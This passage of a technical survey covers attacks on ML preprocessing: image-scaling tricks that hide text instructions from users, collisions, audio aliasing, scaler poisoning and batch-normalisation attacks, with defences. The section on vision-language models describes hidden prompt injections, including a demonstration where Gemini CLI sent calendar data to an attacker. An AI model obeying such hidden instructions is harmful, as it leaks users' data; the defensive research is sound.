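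The ranking changed when the attacker knew the detector. For whole pictures, damping the telltale peaks to a fifth of their strength reduced one frequency method's detection accuracy from 99.9% to 63.1%, but the attack's success rate also fell to 84% and the images became visibly worse. With the small square, detection accuracy fell from 87.1% to 48.5%, and the attack worked as well as before.

Quiring and colleagues expect pixel comparisons to withstand such attacks, because enlarging an image uses every pixel, so a hidden picture would remain in the enlarged copy. They support this with the code of the three libraries and earlier tests of the median filter, but they did not run new adaptive attacks on these detectors. They concede that an attacker making small changes might spread the altered area over several of the patches the detector compares. They recommend combining both approaches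 with a robust resizer.

The detectors' thresholds were set to flag about 1% of unaltered images. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, the detectors would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack. A service could reasonably send flagged images through a safer resizer, but if it rejected them all, it would mostly turn away honest users.

### Hidden instructions for vision-language models

A vision-language model can read text in an image and may follow it as an instruction. Placing text in a model's input for this purpose is called prompt injection. If the text becomes legible only after resizing, the user who uploads the image has no chance to notice it.

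In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. The altered images had large dark areas. Bicubic shrinking turned the background of these areas red, which made black letters visible. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so users didn't see the version the model received.

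The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a program that runs Gemini from the command line. The hidden text made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The attack also depended on how the testers had connected Gemini to Zapier, a service that links applications. They used the default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. A confirmation step would at least have shown the user an unexpected request to send an email.

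Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rate. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates for a program that alters an image, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluates the reply and adjusts the image, for up to 50 rounds. One version of the search succeeded in 87 of 100 trials and another in 91. The abstract gives 84.5% across different scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks without feedback. The paper doesn't explain why the 84.5% differs from the trial results.

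Those figures come from 20 images and one model. Zeeshan and Satti also call the changes imperceptible, but they did not test this on people. Their average distances correspond to a PSNR of roughly 21 to 23 dB, and their worst case to about 13 dB. Quiring and colleagues regard 25 dB as a strong match, so some of the changes were probably visible.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to work text into busy scenes such as foliage or woven fabric, where the letters become easier to recognise as shrinking the image removes detail. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did not report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it in the smaller version. They finalised the images before testing them on any of the four target models.

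The attack's average success rate was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, with little difference between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash. It fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The attack therefore mainly threatens systems that shrink images drastically, for instance to make thumbnails.

An agent can also read a hidden instruction without following it. Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages that AI agents had to use. Gemini-3-Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, against a baseline of 37.33%, but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, against a baseline of 2.33%. If the agent saw all 300 test images, that is 12 cases instead of 7. GPT-4o's rate of harmful actions was similar, at 3.67% against a baseline of 1.67%.

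### Why the success rates differ

| Experiment | Contact with the target model | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeeshan and Satti | Up to 50 rounds of feedback | The injected text or the attacker's aim took effect | 87–91% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 64 pixels | None before the test | The model reported text that it had not reported at 512 pixels | 58.75% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 336 pixels | None before the test | The same | 5.60% |
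| Zhao and colleagues, web agents | None before the test | The agent took a harmful action | about 4% |

Feedback is probably the main reason for the high rate in the first row. An attacker who can try 50 times and keep the best image will do better than one who must work without seeing any replies. The test of success was also looser. It did not require the model to miss the text at full size, so an image whose effect had nothing to do with resizing could have counted as a success.

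For a risk assessment, the relevant row depends on the system. A public chatbot gives attackers the feedback they need. An internal tool that processes incoming documents gives them much less, although they may be able to practise on a public version of the same model. For an agent, the rate of harmful actions matters more than the rate of text recognition and also depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

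Keeping the resizing settings secret offers little protection. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred them from the answers of vision-language models, including versions of GPT and Claude. Such models cut an image into square patches before processing it. Hu and colleagues asked them to count the cells in coloured grids of varying cell size. When cell edges lined up with patch edges, no patch contained a visible boundary and accuracy dropped sharply. The spacing of these drops revealed the patch size, and adding blank margins revealed the size to which the service shrank its images.

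Their experiments used 200 grids for each cell size and repeated each measurement six times. An attacker may need fewer, but an operator could look in the logs for a long series of nearly identical grids.

### Different images with identical output

In a scaling attack, the model receives content that people don't see. Resizing can also discard details that people do see, so the model never receives them. For example, a resizer that averages two neighbouring pixels turns both (100, 100) and (140, 60) into 100, so uniform grey and an edge produce the same output.

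Such collisions are unavoidable whenever an image shrinks and its pixels keep the same range of values, because there are more possible large images than small ones. But most of them involve meaningless noise. Cakiroglu and colleagues looked for colliding images that have different correct answers to the same question. In one of their examples, one picture contains three marks and the other contains two. When both are shrunk to half size, they are identical bit for bit.

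The method relies on the resizers storing their weights as whole numbers, so the effect of a change can be calculated without rounding errors. For bicubic scaling at 2:1, the smallest pattern that leaves the output unchanged alters four neighbouring pixels by 1, −3, 3 and −1. Multiples such as 20, −60, 60 and −20 also work, provided that no pixel goes below 0 or above 255. Repeating the pattern over several rows produces a visible mark in the input. An approximate calculation isn't good enough, as none of the 72 rounded patterns tested for comparison gave an exact match.

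Cakiroglu and colleagues checked 20 configurations of image processors that use bicubic scaling. Their method could produce a collision in the 17 with whole-number ratios and ruled it out in the other three. At a ratio of 1.5:1, any pattern of this kind would have to change some pixel by more than 5 billion, while 8-bit images allow a change of at most 255.

The result covers only patterns that cancel exactly before rounding and that someone could add to any picture with enough room in its pixel values. The three configurations must still have other collisions, for the reason given above, though nobody has shown that these can hide anything meaningful.

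Area scaling was supposed to resist scaling attacks, and it did in tests by Quiring and colleagues, but it still produces collisions. Because it uses every pixel equally, an attacker cannot control the output with a few inconspicuous changes. Changes can still cancel, however, and this is especially easy with a plain average because raising one pixel and lowering its neighbour by the same amount is enough. At the whole-number ratios in the study, area scaling is equivalent to Pillow's box filter, for which Cakiroglu and colleagues found collisions at every ratio they could reconstruct.

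The practical danger is limited for now. An attacker can choose the dimensions of an uploaded image, but photographs rarely have exactly the right size. Of 200 benchmark images that Cakiroglu and colleagues first resized to suit the attack, 48 produced a collision, and only 8 of those had clearly legible marks. Splitting the image into tiles didn't prevent the attack. One model received nine tiles and a thumbnail of the whole picture, and all 20 attempted pairs collided in every part.

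Processing images at their original resolution prevents these collisions. Resizing to a random intermediate size first can move bicubic scaling away from a whole-number ratio, but changing only the scaling method may not help. If a decision depends on fine detail, such as the small print in a scanned contract, the pipeline should send the model a full-resolution crop of the relevant area.

### Sound

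Audio software shrinks recordings too, by reducing the number of samples per second. Speech recognition systems often work with 16,000. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, which Quiring and colleagues use to explain image scaling, this rate can represent only frequencies up to half its value, or 8 kHz. Higher frequencies don't simply disappear. If a 15 kHz tone is sampled 16,000 times a second, sample number n has the value

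cos(2π · 15n/16) = cos(2πn − 2πn/16) = cos(2π · n/16)

which is exactly the value for a tone of 1 kHz. A program that converts a recording from 48,000 to 16,000 samples by keeping every third one therefore turns a high tone, which many adults hear poorly, into one in the middle of the speech range.

A low-pass filter prevents this by removing everything above 8 kHz before the program discards any samples. Good resampling libraries include one, but a developer who writes the conversion by hand may forget it. The auditor can run a 15 kHz tone through the pipeline and check whether anything appears at 1 kHz.

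A filter in the resampling code can remove only frequencies that are still high when they reach it. Xiao and colleagues mention DolphinAttack, which used ultrasound to send inaudible commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Google Now. If the microphone has already converted such a signal into audible frequencies, the software cannot distinguish it from speech by frequency alone.

The next step, the speech front end, can produce collisions. It typically cuts the sound into short frames and measures the strength of each frequency, ignoring the phase, which describes how the waves are shifted in time. A frame with the samples 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse, 4, 3, 2, 1, are different sounds with exactly the same frequency strengths. Real front ends use overlapping frames, so reversing one also affects its neighbours and an exact collision is harder to construct. An attacker may not need an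 exact collision if a recogniser can still transcribe speech that people hear as noise.

### Choosing protections

No single measure covers all the attacks on image resizing:

| Measure | Picture hidden in a few pixels | Text hidden in texture | Exact collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only images that need no shrinking | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Resize with anti-aliasing | Makes it visible at full size | Almost no effect | Does not reliably prevent it |
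| Show the user the resized image | The user can see the picture | The user may be able to read the text | The user can notice that a detail is missing |
| Compare several sizes | Detects most whole-picture attacks | Blocks more than half | Untested |

Trail of Bits recommends the first measure, a limit on the dimensions of uploads. Enlarging smaller images does not create the same vulnerability, because enlargement uses every pixel. The limit inconveniences people who upload phone photographs, and shrinking their images in the browser would only move the vulnerable step there. The limit suits services that control the source of their images.

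Anti-aliasing means smoothing an image before or while shrinking it, as area scaling and Pillow's wider kernels do. It takes little compute and makes the original attack much harder, so there is rarely a reason to leave it off. But it hardly affected the images by Zhao and colleagues. Area scaling reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 67%, and median filtering and blurring did no better. This was expected because smoothing removes fine detail, and the letters in these images are large shapes that emerge when that detail is gone.

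A preview of the resized image helps only if someone looks at it, so it is useless for an agent that collects images from websites by itself. Trail of Bits advises showing a preview even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The preview has to be the exact image that the model receives, since one made with another library may look different.

ScaleGuard, a defence by Zhao and colleagues, automatically compares what the model reads in an image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, made with three sizes and three resizing methods. It rejects the image if text consistently appears only in the smaller versions. This reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attackers had trained their image generator on examples that escaped ScaleGuard, the defence still reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of 70 harmless images, but with so few images the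 false alarm rate could still be up to about 4%. ScaleGuard also needs ten model calls per image, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay.

Trail of Bits considers limits on actions the strongest defence for systems that can act on what they read. Text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive action, such as sending an email, unless the user confirms it. This requirement also applies to instructions that are visible at every image size.

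The operator's choice has to apply to the last resize before the model. An application may shrink an upload carefully and then pass it to a model whose own software shrinks it again with a fixed two-pixel kernel. The auditor should save and inspect the pixel array that the model receives. This is usually impossible with a commercial service, so the operator should ask the provider which input sizes it leaves unchanged and resize images to one of those.

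## Choosing a normalisation and protecting its fitted statistics

Suppose the website in the running example refits its scaler every night on that day's clients, to keep up with changing traffic, but keeps the classifier's weights fixed. The clients then help set four of the seven numbers that determine every score. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that attackers usually can't access an existing training database but may be able to supply new data for it, for example through honeypots, which are decoy systems that collect malicious software. In the running example, attackers can supply data to the scaler just by sending requests to the website.

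### Ten records among a thousand

The day's data contains 1,000 clients whose requests per minute, r, have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. An attacker adds ten clients that each send 2,000 requests of average length in one minute. In general, adding k records with the value v to n existing records gives

new mean = μ + ε(v − μ)

new variance = (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v − μ)²

where μ and σ are the old mean and standard deviation and ε = k / (n + k) is the injected share, here just under 1%. The mean rises from 20 to 39.6 and the standard deviation from 10 to 196, while the statistics for bytes per request, b, hardly change.

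For the busy client with r = 50 and b = 700, z_r falls from 3 to 0.05 and the score from 5 to −0.89. Its probability of abuse drops from 0.993 to 0.29, so the website lets it through. At 700 bytes per request, the website now blocks a client only above 137 requests a minute, instead of 25. The change also helps every other abusive client, and it lasts until the website refits the normalisation without the injected records.

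Most of the drop in the busy client's score comes from the change in the standard deviation. If only the mean had moved, the score would be 1.08 and the website would still block the client. If only the standard deviation had moved, the score would be −0.69. The variance grows with the square of the distance between the injected value and the mean, so a single record with r = 2,000 is enough to raise the standard deviation to 63 and lower the score to −0.12.

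After the ten records are injected, rates from 0 to 60 requests per minute map to z_r values between only −0.20 and 0.10, so the classifier can barely tell clients apart by request rate. Retraining the classifier on the same data could compensate, but the weight of z_r would have to rise from 2 to about 39. Many training programs penalise such large weights, and retraining would also let the injected records influence the weights.

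The opposite attack, which would lock out busy customers by making the standard deviation too small, requires far more records. Adding k average clients only reduces the standard deviation to 10·√(n / (n + k)), so the attacker would need 3,000 records to halve it.

### Breakdown points

Min-max scaling is even easier to poison. If the original range is 0 to 60, a client with r = 50 gets a scaled value of 0.83. One record with r = 2,000 extends the range to 2,000, and the same client's scaled value drops to 0.025.

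The attack has much less effect on scaling by median and interquartile range. If r is roughly normally distributed, the busy client's scaled value is 2.22 before the attack and 2.19 after all ten injected records. The median and quartiles depend on the order of the values, so ten extreme records move each only a few places up the sorted list, whether the attacker sends 2,000 requests or two million. The median rises from 20 to 20.1 and the upper quartile from 26.7 to 27.0.

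Statisticians describe this with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad records that can move a statistic arbitrarily far. One record is enough to move the mean, standard deviation, minimum or maximum, so their breakdown point is practically zero in a large dataset. The breakdown point is 50% for the median and 25% for the interquartile range, because the upper quartile becomes an injected value once more than a quarter of the records are injected. With 1,000 honest records, an attacker would need to inject 334 to shift the interquartile range this way.

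The table shows the busy client's score as the number of injected records grows. The weights are converted to each scaler's units, so all three versions start with the same score and block at the same raw values.

| Injected records with r = 2,000 | Standardisation | Min-max | Median and interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −4.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −4.7 | 4.9 |
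| 100 | −1.5 | −4.7 | 4.1 |
| 300 | −2.0 | −4.7 | 1.9 |
| 340 | −2.1 | −4.7 | −1.0 |

The damage becomes unlimited at the breakdown point, but smaller attacks can still change some decisions. At 300 injected records, a client with r = 30 and b = 700, whose score was originally 1, is already admitted. If a breakdown point of 25% is too low, developers can replace the interquartile range with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median and has a breakdown point of 50%.

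The percentages are shares of records, and the website creates one record per address, so an attacker with 334 addresses counts as 334 clients. Limiting how many records each network or account can contribute to a refit makes the attack harder.

### Attackers who stay within the limits

Excluding blocked clients from the refit would keep out all ten of the attacker's clients, but even without an attacker, each refit would then leave out the busiest remaining customers and lower the limit. Suppose everyone sends requests of average length, so the website blocks clients above 30 requests a minute. Without those clients, the mean drops to about 17.1 and the standard deviation to 7.9, and the next refit lowers the limit to 25. Repeating this on similar traffic the following night lowers it to 22.

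An attacker can also move a fitted mean by sending records that are just inconspicuous enough to be accepted. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far the mean can move. The detector in the paper stores the mean of the training records, raises an alarm if a new record is further from it than a fixed radius, and updates the mean with the records it accepts. The attacker knows the detector and its data but can only add records. The best strategy is to place each one at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the planned attack, so that the mean gradually moves that way.

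The result depends on what the detector does with old data. If it starts with n records and keeps everything, i injected records can move the mean by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. If it keeps a fixed number of records, n, and discards the average whenever a new record arrives, the shift is i/n. Moving the mean by three radii takes at least 19 times as many injected records as there were original ones in the first case, but only three times as many in the second. A detector that never forgets is therefore much harder to poison, but it also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes in traffic.

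Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that discards the stored record most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations with 100 stored records and 500 injected ones, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of injected records. With many features, it grew faster than under the simpler rule.

These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a fraction ν, and the detector accepts all honest records, the expected shift cannot exceed ν / (1 − ν) radii. Kloft and Laskov applied this bound to 2,950 normal web requests and examples of 20 kinds of attack, all represented by the three-byte sequences they contained. The attacks lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted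 threshold of 15.2%, poisoning failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

The distances were short partly because the researchers had made the attacks resemble normal requests in everything except their malicious content. An attack that looks less like normal traffic would need a larger share of the traffic. But 15% is hard to supply only on a busy site. On a website with 1,000 honest clients a day, an attacker would need to add about 180.

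As a defence, Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that trigger an alarm. Their detector started at 0.1%, and they suggest stopping updates if the rate exceeds 0.5%. For instance, the operator can collect new data for a day and estimate the rate before using that data for an update. The method works because, as the mean moves towards the attack, harmless requests on the other side fall outside the radius and trigger alarms.

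It would not protect the website's scaler. The ten injected records lower the average client's score from −2 to −2.2, so they cause no additional false alarms. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector whose radius stays fixed, whereas a standard scaler also refits the spread. The website therefore has to check for missed attacks as well, for example by watching for a sudden fall in the share of clients it blocks.

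Inflating the spread also works against more complex baselines. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) evaluates poisoning of a detector for backbone networks and develops a defence. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the training data varies most. It treats variation along these directions as normal and flags the rest. An attacker can send extra traffic of varying volume along the route of a planned attack, so that the detector learns to treat such variation as normal. In earlier tests of this kind of detector, adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. Raising the volume slowly, by 5% a week for three weeks, gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

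PCA looked much safer in a recent comparison. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on supposedly normal data from a water treatment testbed, to which they had added attack records equal to 1–10% of that data. At 1%, the F1 score of one nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.88 to 0.40, while PCA's score never fell by more than 0.045 at any level. A few attack records in the training data can serve as close neighbours for later attacks, but they have little influence on a summary of the whole dataset, which is what PCA uses.

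The two PCA results are compatible because the attackers behaved differently. Ozbek and colleagues chose their attack records at random or by their closeness to the average, and did not optimise them against any detector. They also set each detector's alarm threshold with clean, labelled data, which an operator may not have. Their study came close to testing an attack on a scaler but did not test one. In the test that altered normal records, they added noise only after min-max scaling and clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1, so the noise could not change the scaler's minimum or maximum. An operator has to calculate the damage from an attack on a scaler using the formulas, as in the website example, or measure it on the system in question.

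### Failures without an attacker

Dividing by a very small standard deviation magnifies noise. Suppose the website adds the number of header lines per request as a feature, and nearly all its training data comes from one browser version, so the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 0.01. A client whose browser sends one extra line has a scaled value of 100. Even with a weight of 0.1, the feature adds 10 to the client's score, and the website blocks the client. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum for the divisor, based on the smallest meaningful difference in the feature. For header lines, a minimum of 1 would reduce the amount added to the score from 10 to 0.1.

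If a feature is constant in the training data, its standard deviation is 0, and dividing by it produces NaN or infinity. Software can avoid this by dividing by 1 instead, but the classifier still hasn't been trained on any other value of the feature. In a neural network, the weight on that input starts at a random value, and training cannot correct it because the scaled feature is always 0. If the feature later changes, the effect on the network's output depends largely on that random weight.

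Deleting constant features avoids the accident but can discard a useful warning. Ozbek and colleagues removed seven columns that never changed in the water treatment data. This did not hurt their test results, because these columns couldn't help to distinguish attacks from normal operation. But in a working plant, a value that changes for the first time in years deserves attention. A simple rule outside the classifier can raise an alarm when this happens.

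Scaling by the interquartile range fails on features that are usually zero. If more than three quarters of the website's clients have no failed logins, both quartiles are 0, so the divisor is 0. The median absolute deviation is also 0. These robust statistics are unaffected by the minority of clients with failed logins, which includes anyone guessing passwords.

Values can also fall outside the range seen in training. *BGA* uses min-max scaling partly because a range of 0 to 1 suits the activation functions in its neural network, which respond most strongly to moderate inputs. But if the fitted range is 0 to 60 requests a minute, a client that sends 300 has a scaled value of 5. The linear model handles this sensibly because its score continues to rise, but a network may not have learned to handle such a value.

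Clipping keeps every value within the range but makes extremes indistinguishable. If the scaler clips at 60, clients with r = 60 and r = 6,000 get the same value for that feature. The effect on decisions depends on how much the other features can offset the clipped one. Suppose the website clips z_r at 2, which corresponds to 40 requests a minute. A client that sends 60-byte requests has z_b = −2.2, so its score cannot exceed 2·2 − 2.2 − 2 = −0.2, and the website admits it at any request rate. With a limit of 3, even a client with empty requests would score 1.5 at high rates and be blocked. Before setting a limit, developers should calculate the lowest score a client can reach with the clipped feature at its maximum.

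A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so large numbers can lose their last digits. Timestamps in seconds since 1970 now have ten digits, and at that size neighbouring 32-bit floating-point values are 128 apart. Two requests more than a minute apart can therefore receive the same timestamp, and subtracting the mean afterwards doesn't restore the difference.

Computing the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean can fail even with 64-bit floating-point numbers. For values near one billion with a standard deviation of 10, both terms are about 10¹⁸, where neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 128 apart, so the true variance of 100 is lost to rounding. The result may be zero or even negative, and the square root of a negative number is NaN. Subtracting a suitable constant, such as the first value, from all the values before any other calculation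 avoids the problem.

### The case for min-max scaling

Yang, Moubayed and colleagues (2021) chose min-max scaling for security software, even though one record can badly distort it. In *Multi-Perspective Content Delivery Networks Security Framework Using Optimized Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, they searched 169 gigabytes of unlabelled access logs for attacks on a content delivery network, a group of servers that store copies of web content close to users. They argue that min-max scaling gives all features the same range and that its greater sensitivity to outliers helps algorithms find anomalies.

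The case for min-max scaling is stronger when the range is fitted on clean data. If that range is 0 to 60 and the scaler doesn't clip, a client with r = 2,000 gets a scaled value of 33, which any reasonable detector will flag. If the fitting data already includes that client, it gets a value of 1, the same as an ordinary maximum in another feature, and all clients from 0 to 60 fall between 0 and 0.03. Scaling by median and interquartile range would put the ten clients from the example at about 145, compared with 2.19 for the busy client, so a detector that adds up distances across features would find the ten more easily.

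For some detectors, the choice of normalisation makes no difference. Yang and colleagues used an isolation forest, which separates records by random splits and treats those it can separate quickly as anomalies. Standard implementations choose each split at random between a feature's smallest and largest values, so stretching or shifting the feature has no effect. Yang and colleagues write that different scalers often perform very similarly and that normalisation had little influence on their final results.

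Min-max scaling is a good choice when the limits don't come from observed data. For pixel brightness, developers can write the limits 0 and 255 into the code, so no image can change them.

Normalisation can also weaken an attack by limiting how large a value one participant can supply. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*. In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different features of the same people train a model together. A bank and a financial company, for example, might jointly assess loan applications. Each converts its features into a vector called an embedding, and a shared model combines the embeddings into a decision. A dishonest participant can replace its embedding with one designed to force a particular decision.

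Normalising the embeddings reduced the success rate of one attack on banking data from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features. On images of handwritten digits, the success rate fell from 85% to 0% when the attacker held 30%. When the attacker held more than half the features, the attacks worked about as well as before. The lower figures may be too optimistic. Qiu and colleagues expected normalisation to interfere with how their attack searches for a suitable embedding, and an attacker who knew about the defence could look for another method. This kind of normalisation limits each embedding individually, so its success is little evidence that a scaler fitted on data from many users is safe.

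### Choosing a scaler for each feature

A pipeline can use different scalers for different features. The choice depends on how the values are distributed and on who can produce extreme ones.

| Feature | What can go wrong | Suitable scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Anyone can send extreme values | Fixed cap, then median and interquartile range |
| Bytes per request | The permitted maximum is far above usual values | Logarithm, then median and interquartile range |
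| Failed logins | Most values are 0, so the interquartile range is 0 | Logarithm of the count plus 1, without fitted statistics |
| Header lines per request | The spread may be close to 0 | Standardisation with a minimum divisor |
| Logged in or not | Scaling adds nothing | 0 or 1, unscaled |
| Pixel brightness | Observed limits may be too narrow | Min-max with 0 and 255 as fixed limits |

The software should cap values before it fits the statistics, so that the cap limits each record's influence. If the website treats every r above 60 as 60, the ten injected records raise the mean to only 20.4 and the standard deviation to only 10.7. Even with ordinary standardisation, the busy client then scores 4.5 and stays blocked. The cap has to be a fixed setting, because an attacker could move a cap derived from the same data. As with missing lengths, a separate feature can record that a value exceeded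 the cap.

A logarithm also reduces the influence of extreme values but keeps them in order. The value 2,000 is 100 times the average of 20, but its natural logarithm, 7.6, is only about 2.5 times that of 20. An extreme record can still move the mean of the logarithms, so it is still useful to apply a robust scaler afterwards.

Some models need no scaler. A decision tree works equally well when trained on features in raw units. For a linear model, developers can merge the scaler's statistics into the weights after training, as in the formula for the website's score in raw units. Then there is no separate scaler file for anyone to alter or refit by mistake.

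### Controlling who refits the statistics and how

If the scaler's statistics stay fixed after training, an attacker cannot use new data to shift them. *INTACT* (2026), a paper on detecting violations in encrypted traffic, applies its training statistics unchanged to test sets in which the researchers doubled or tripled the duration of every connection. If they had refitted the scaler on the tripled durations, the mean and standard deviation would also have tripled, and every scaled duration would have been the same as before. Refitting can therefore hide a real change. If all the website's clients tripled their request rates during an attack, a scaler fitted on that day's traffic would make the day look normal.

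Fixed statistics become outdated if honest traffic changes, so the website will eventually need a refit. A named person should start it rather than a nightly script, and someone else should approve it. The data should come from a period that the operator has examined, with a limit on how much any one source contributes. The developers should normally retrain the classifier at the same time, because its weights depend on the scaler's units. Before approving the result, they can score the same recorded clients with the old and new versions and review every decision that changed, which in the poisoning example would include the one about the busy client.

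A cap on change per refit stops sudden jumps. Suppose the website allows the mean to move by at most a tenth of the previous standard deviation, and the standard deviation to grow by at most 10%. The ten injected records could then raise the mean only to 21 and the standard deviation only to 11, which leaves the busy client with a score of 4.3. But a patient attacker can use the full allowance every time. After n refits, the client's scaled request rate is

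z_r = 4 / 1.1ⁿ − 1

and the website admits it from the 11th refit onwards. With nightly refits, the cap delays the attack by less than two weeks. The website therefore also needs a limit on the total change since the last version that a person reviewed. If the mean can never exceed 22 or the standard deviation 12 without a new review, the busy client's score stays at 3.7 or more. When a refit reaches a limit, the software should keep the old statistics and alert someone, since either an attack or a genuine change in traffic could be the cause.

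The approved statistics belong in one package with the classifier and the record of its extraction code. The package should also list the name, order and unit of each feature, the period and number of records used for fitting, and any caps or minimum divisors. This prevents someone from combining a new scaler with an old classifier and lets an auditor reproduce the statistics.

A digital signature lets the pipeline detect changes made to the package after approval. The person who approves the package signs it with a secret key, and the pipeline checks the signature with the matching public key. This is safer than a checksum stored next to the file, because an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the checksum. The signing key should not be on the server that runs the classifier, or anyone who takes over that server could sign their own statistics.

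A signature cannot show that the statistics were computed from clean data. If the ten injected records are in the approved dataset, the pipeline will accept a correctly signed standard deviation of 196. An attacker might also replace the current package with an older one that has a valid signature but outdated statistics. The pipeline should therefore check the version number as well as the signature, and accept an older version only when an authorised person has ordered a rollback.

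## Judging normalisation that is recomputed from incoming data

If the website refits its scaler once a night, someone can check the new statistics before they take effect. Some neural networks leave no time for this check because they normalise each input with statistics from the batch it arrives in. One user's input can therefore change the answer another user gets.

### Batch normalisation

Servers often process inputs in groups, or batches, because graphics processors are more efficient that way. Inside a neural network, the number that a unit computes for an input is an activation. Batch normalisation standardises activations much as a scaler standardises features, so that the next layer receives values of a familiar size:

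y = γ · (a − μ) / σ + β

Here, a is the activation, μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Image networks usually have one μ and one σ per channel. A channel is the output of one pattern detector, such as one for vertical edges, across the whole image.

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch, and the software keeps a running average of both. After training, the network normally uses these stored averages, so each answer depends only on its own input. But in PyTorch, a neural network library, a new model is in training mode until the developer switches it to evaluation mode. If the developer forgets, the model keeps normalising with the current batch's μ and σ, and every request also changes the stored averages.

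### The same batch in fog and under attack

Other developers deliberately normalise with the current batch's statistics. Suppose four images produce activations of 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one channel, and the stored statistics match this batch, with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.48. The last activation normalises to +1.52. If fog then halves all four activations, the last becomes 2.5. With the stored statistics, it normalises to −0.17, which becomes 0 if the next step is max(0, x). With statistics computed from the foggy batch, it normalises to +1.52 again.

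This is the simplest form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. Other methods also change some of the model's parameters after each batch. TENT, for example, adjusts γ and β to make the model's predictions more confident.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the benefit on three standard collections of images with artificial noise, blur, snow and similar faults. At medium severity, all six methods they tried raised accuracy, by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 10 on CIFAR-100-C and 12 on ImageNet-C. When they kept the stored statistics and adjusted only γ and β, the gains vanished. These methods therefore depend on the recomputed statistics, which an attacker can exploit.

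Replacing the 1 in the clear batch with 50 raises the mean to 15 and the standard deviation to 20.2. The last activation then normalises to −0.49, though its own input is unchanged. If the outlier were a million, the other three activations would all normalise to about −0.58, leaving almost no difference between them for the next layer to use.

If the website standardised each minute's clients against one another, a single extreme client could distort the scaler as in the previous section. The attacker would have to repeat this every minute, but no reviewer could step in first.

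### An attacker who can see the whole batch

Real networks have many batch normalisation layers, and an attacker can control the pixels but not the activations directly. Wu and colleagues therefore computed malicious images step by step, changing the pixels at each step to move the model's prediction for another image closer to the prediction they wanted. They assume an attacker, such as a malicious insider, who knows the model's current parameters and can read, but not change, the other images in the batch. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or knowledge of which adaptation method the victim uses.

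Each batch contained 200 images. The aim of one attack was to make the model assign a randomly chosen wrong label to one particular image, and the aim of another was to cause as many errors as possible on all the honest images. The table gives the results for the simplest method, which only recomputes the statistics.

| Images | Accuracy gained by adapting | Accuracy lost with 5% malicious images | Accuracy lost with 10% | Chosen image gets the attacker's label with 5% | With 10% |
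|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | over 5 points | 5.0 points | 9.4 points | 26% | 55% |
| CIFAR-100-C | over 10 points | 7.2 points | 13.4 points | 47% | 94% |
| ImageNet-C | over 12 points | 19.2 points | 31.2 points | 99% | 100% |

If attackers fill a tenth of some ImageNet-C batches, adaptation still improves average accuracy until the attacked batches make up about 38% of the total (12 / 31.2 ≈ 0.38). This assumes that corrupted images are always present, as in these datasets. When conditions match those of training, adapting gains little and still leaves the model exposed to attack.

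Average accuracy matters less when an attacker can gain from changing a single decision. Wu and colleagues used 40 malicious images out of 200 to give a chosen image the attacker's label in more than 75% of trials on CIFAR-10-C. They kept the loss of accuracy to about 2 points by also penalising errors on the other images. A service that checks identity documents should not accept this risk, though one that sorts holiday photographs might.

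### Attackers with less access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, object that this attacker knows too much, because users of a cloud service can't normally read one another's inputs and an adapting model's parameters change constantly. The attacker in their paper knows only the original model, which is often public, and trains a copy to imitate the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs. In their setup, attackers supply half of all inputs, which is a generous share to give them.

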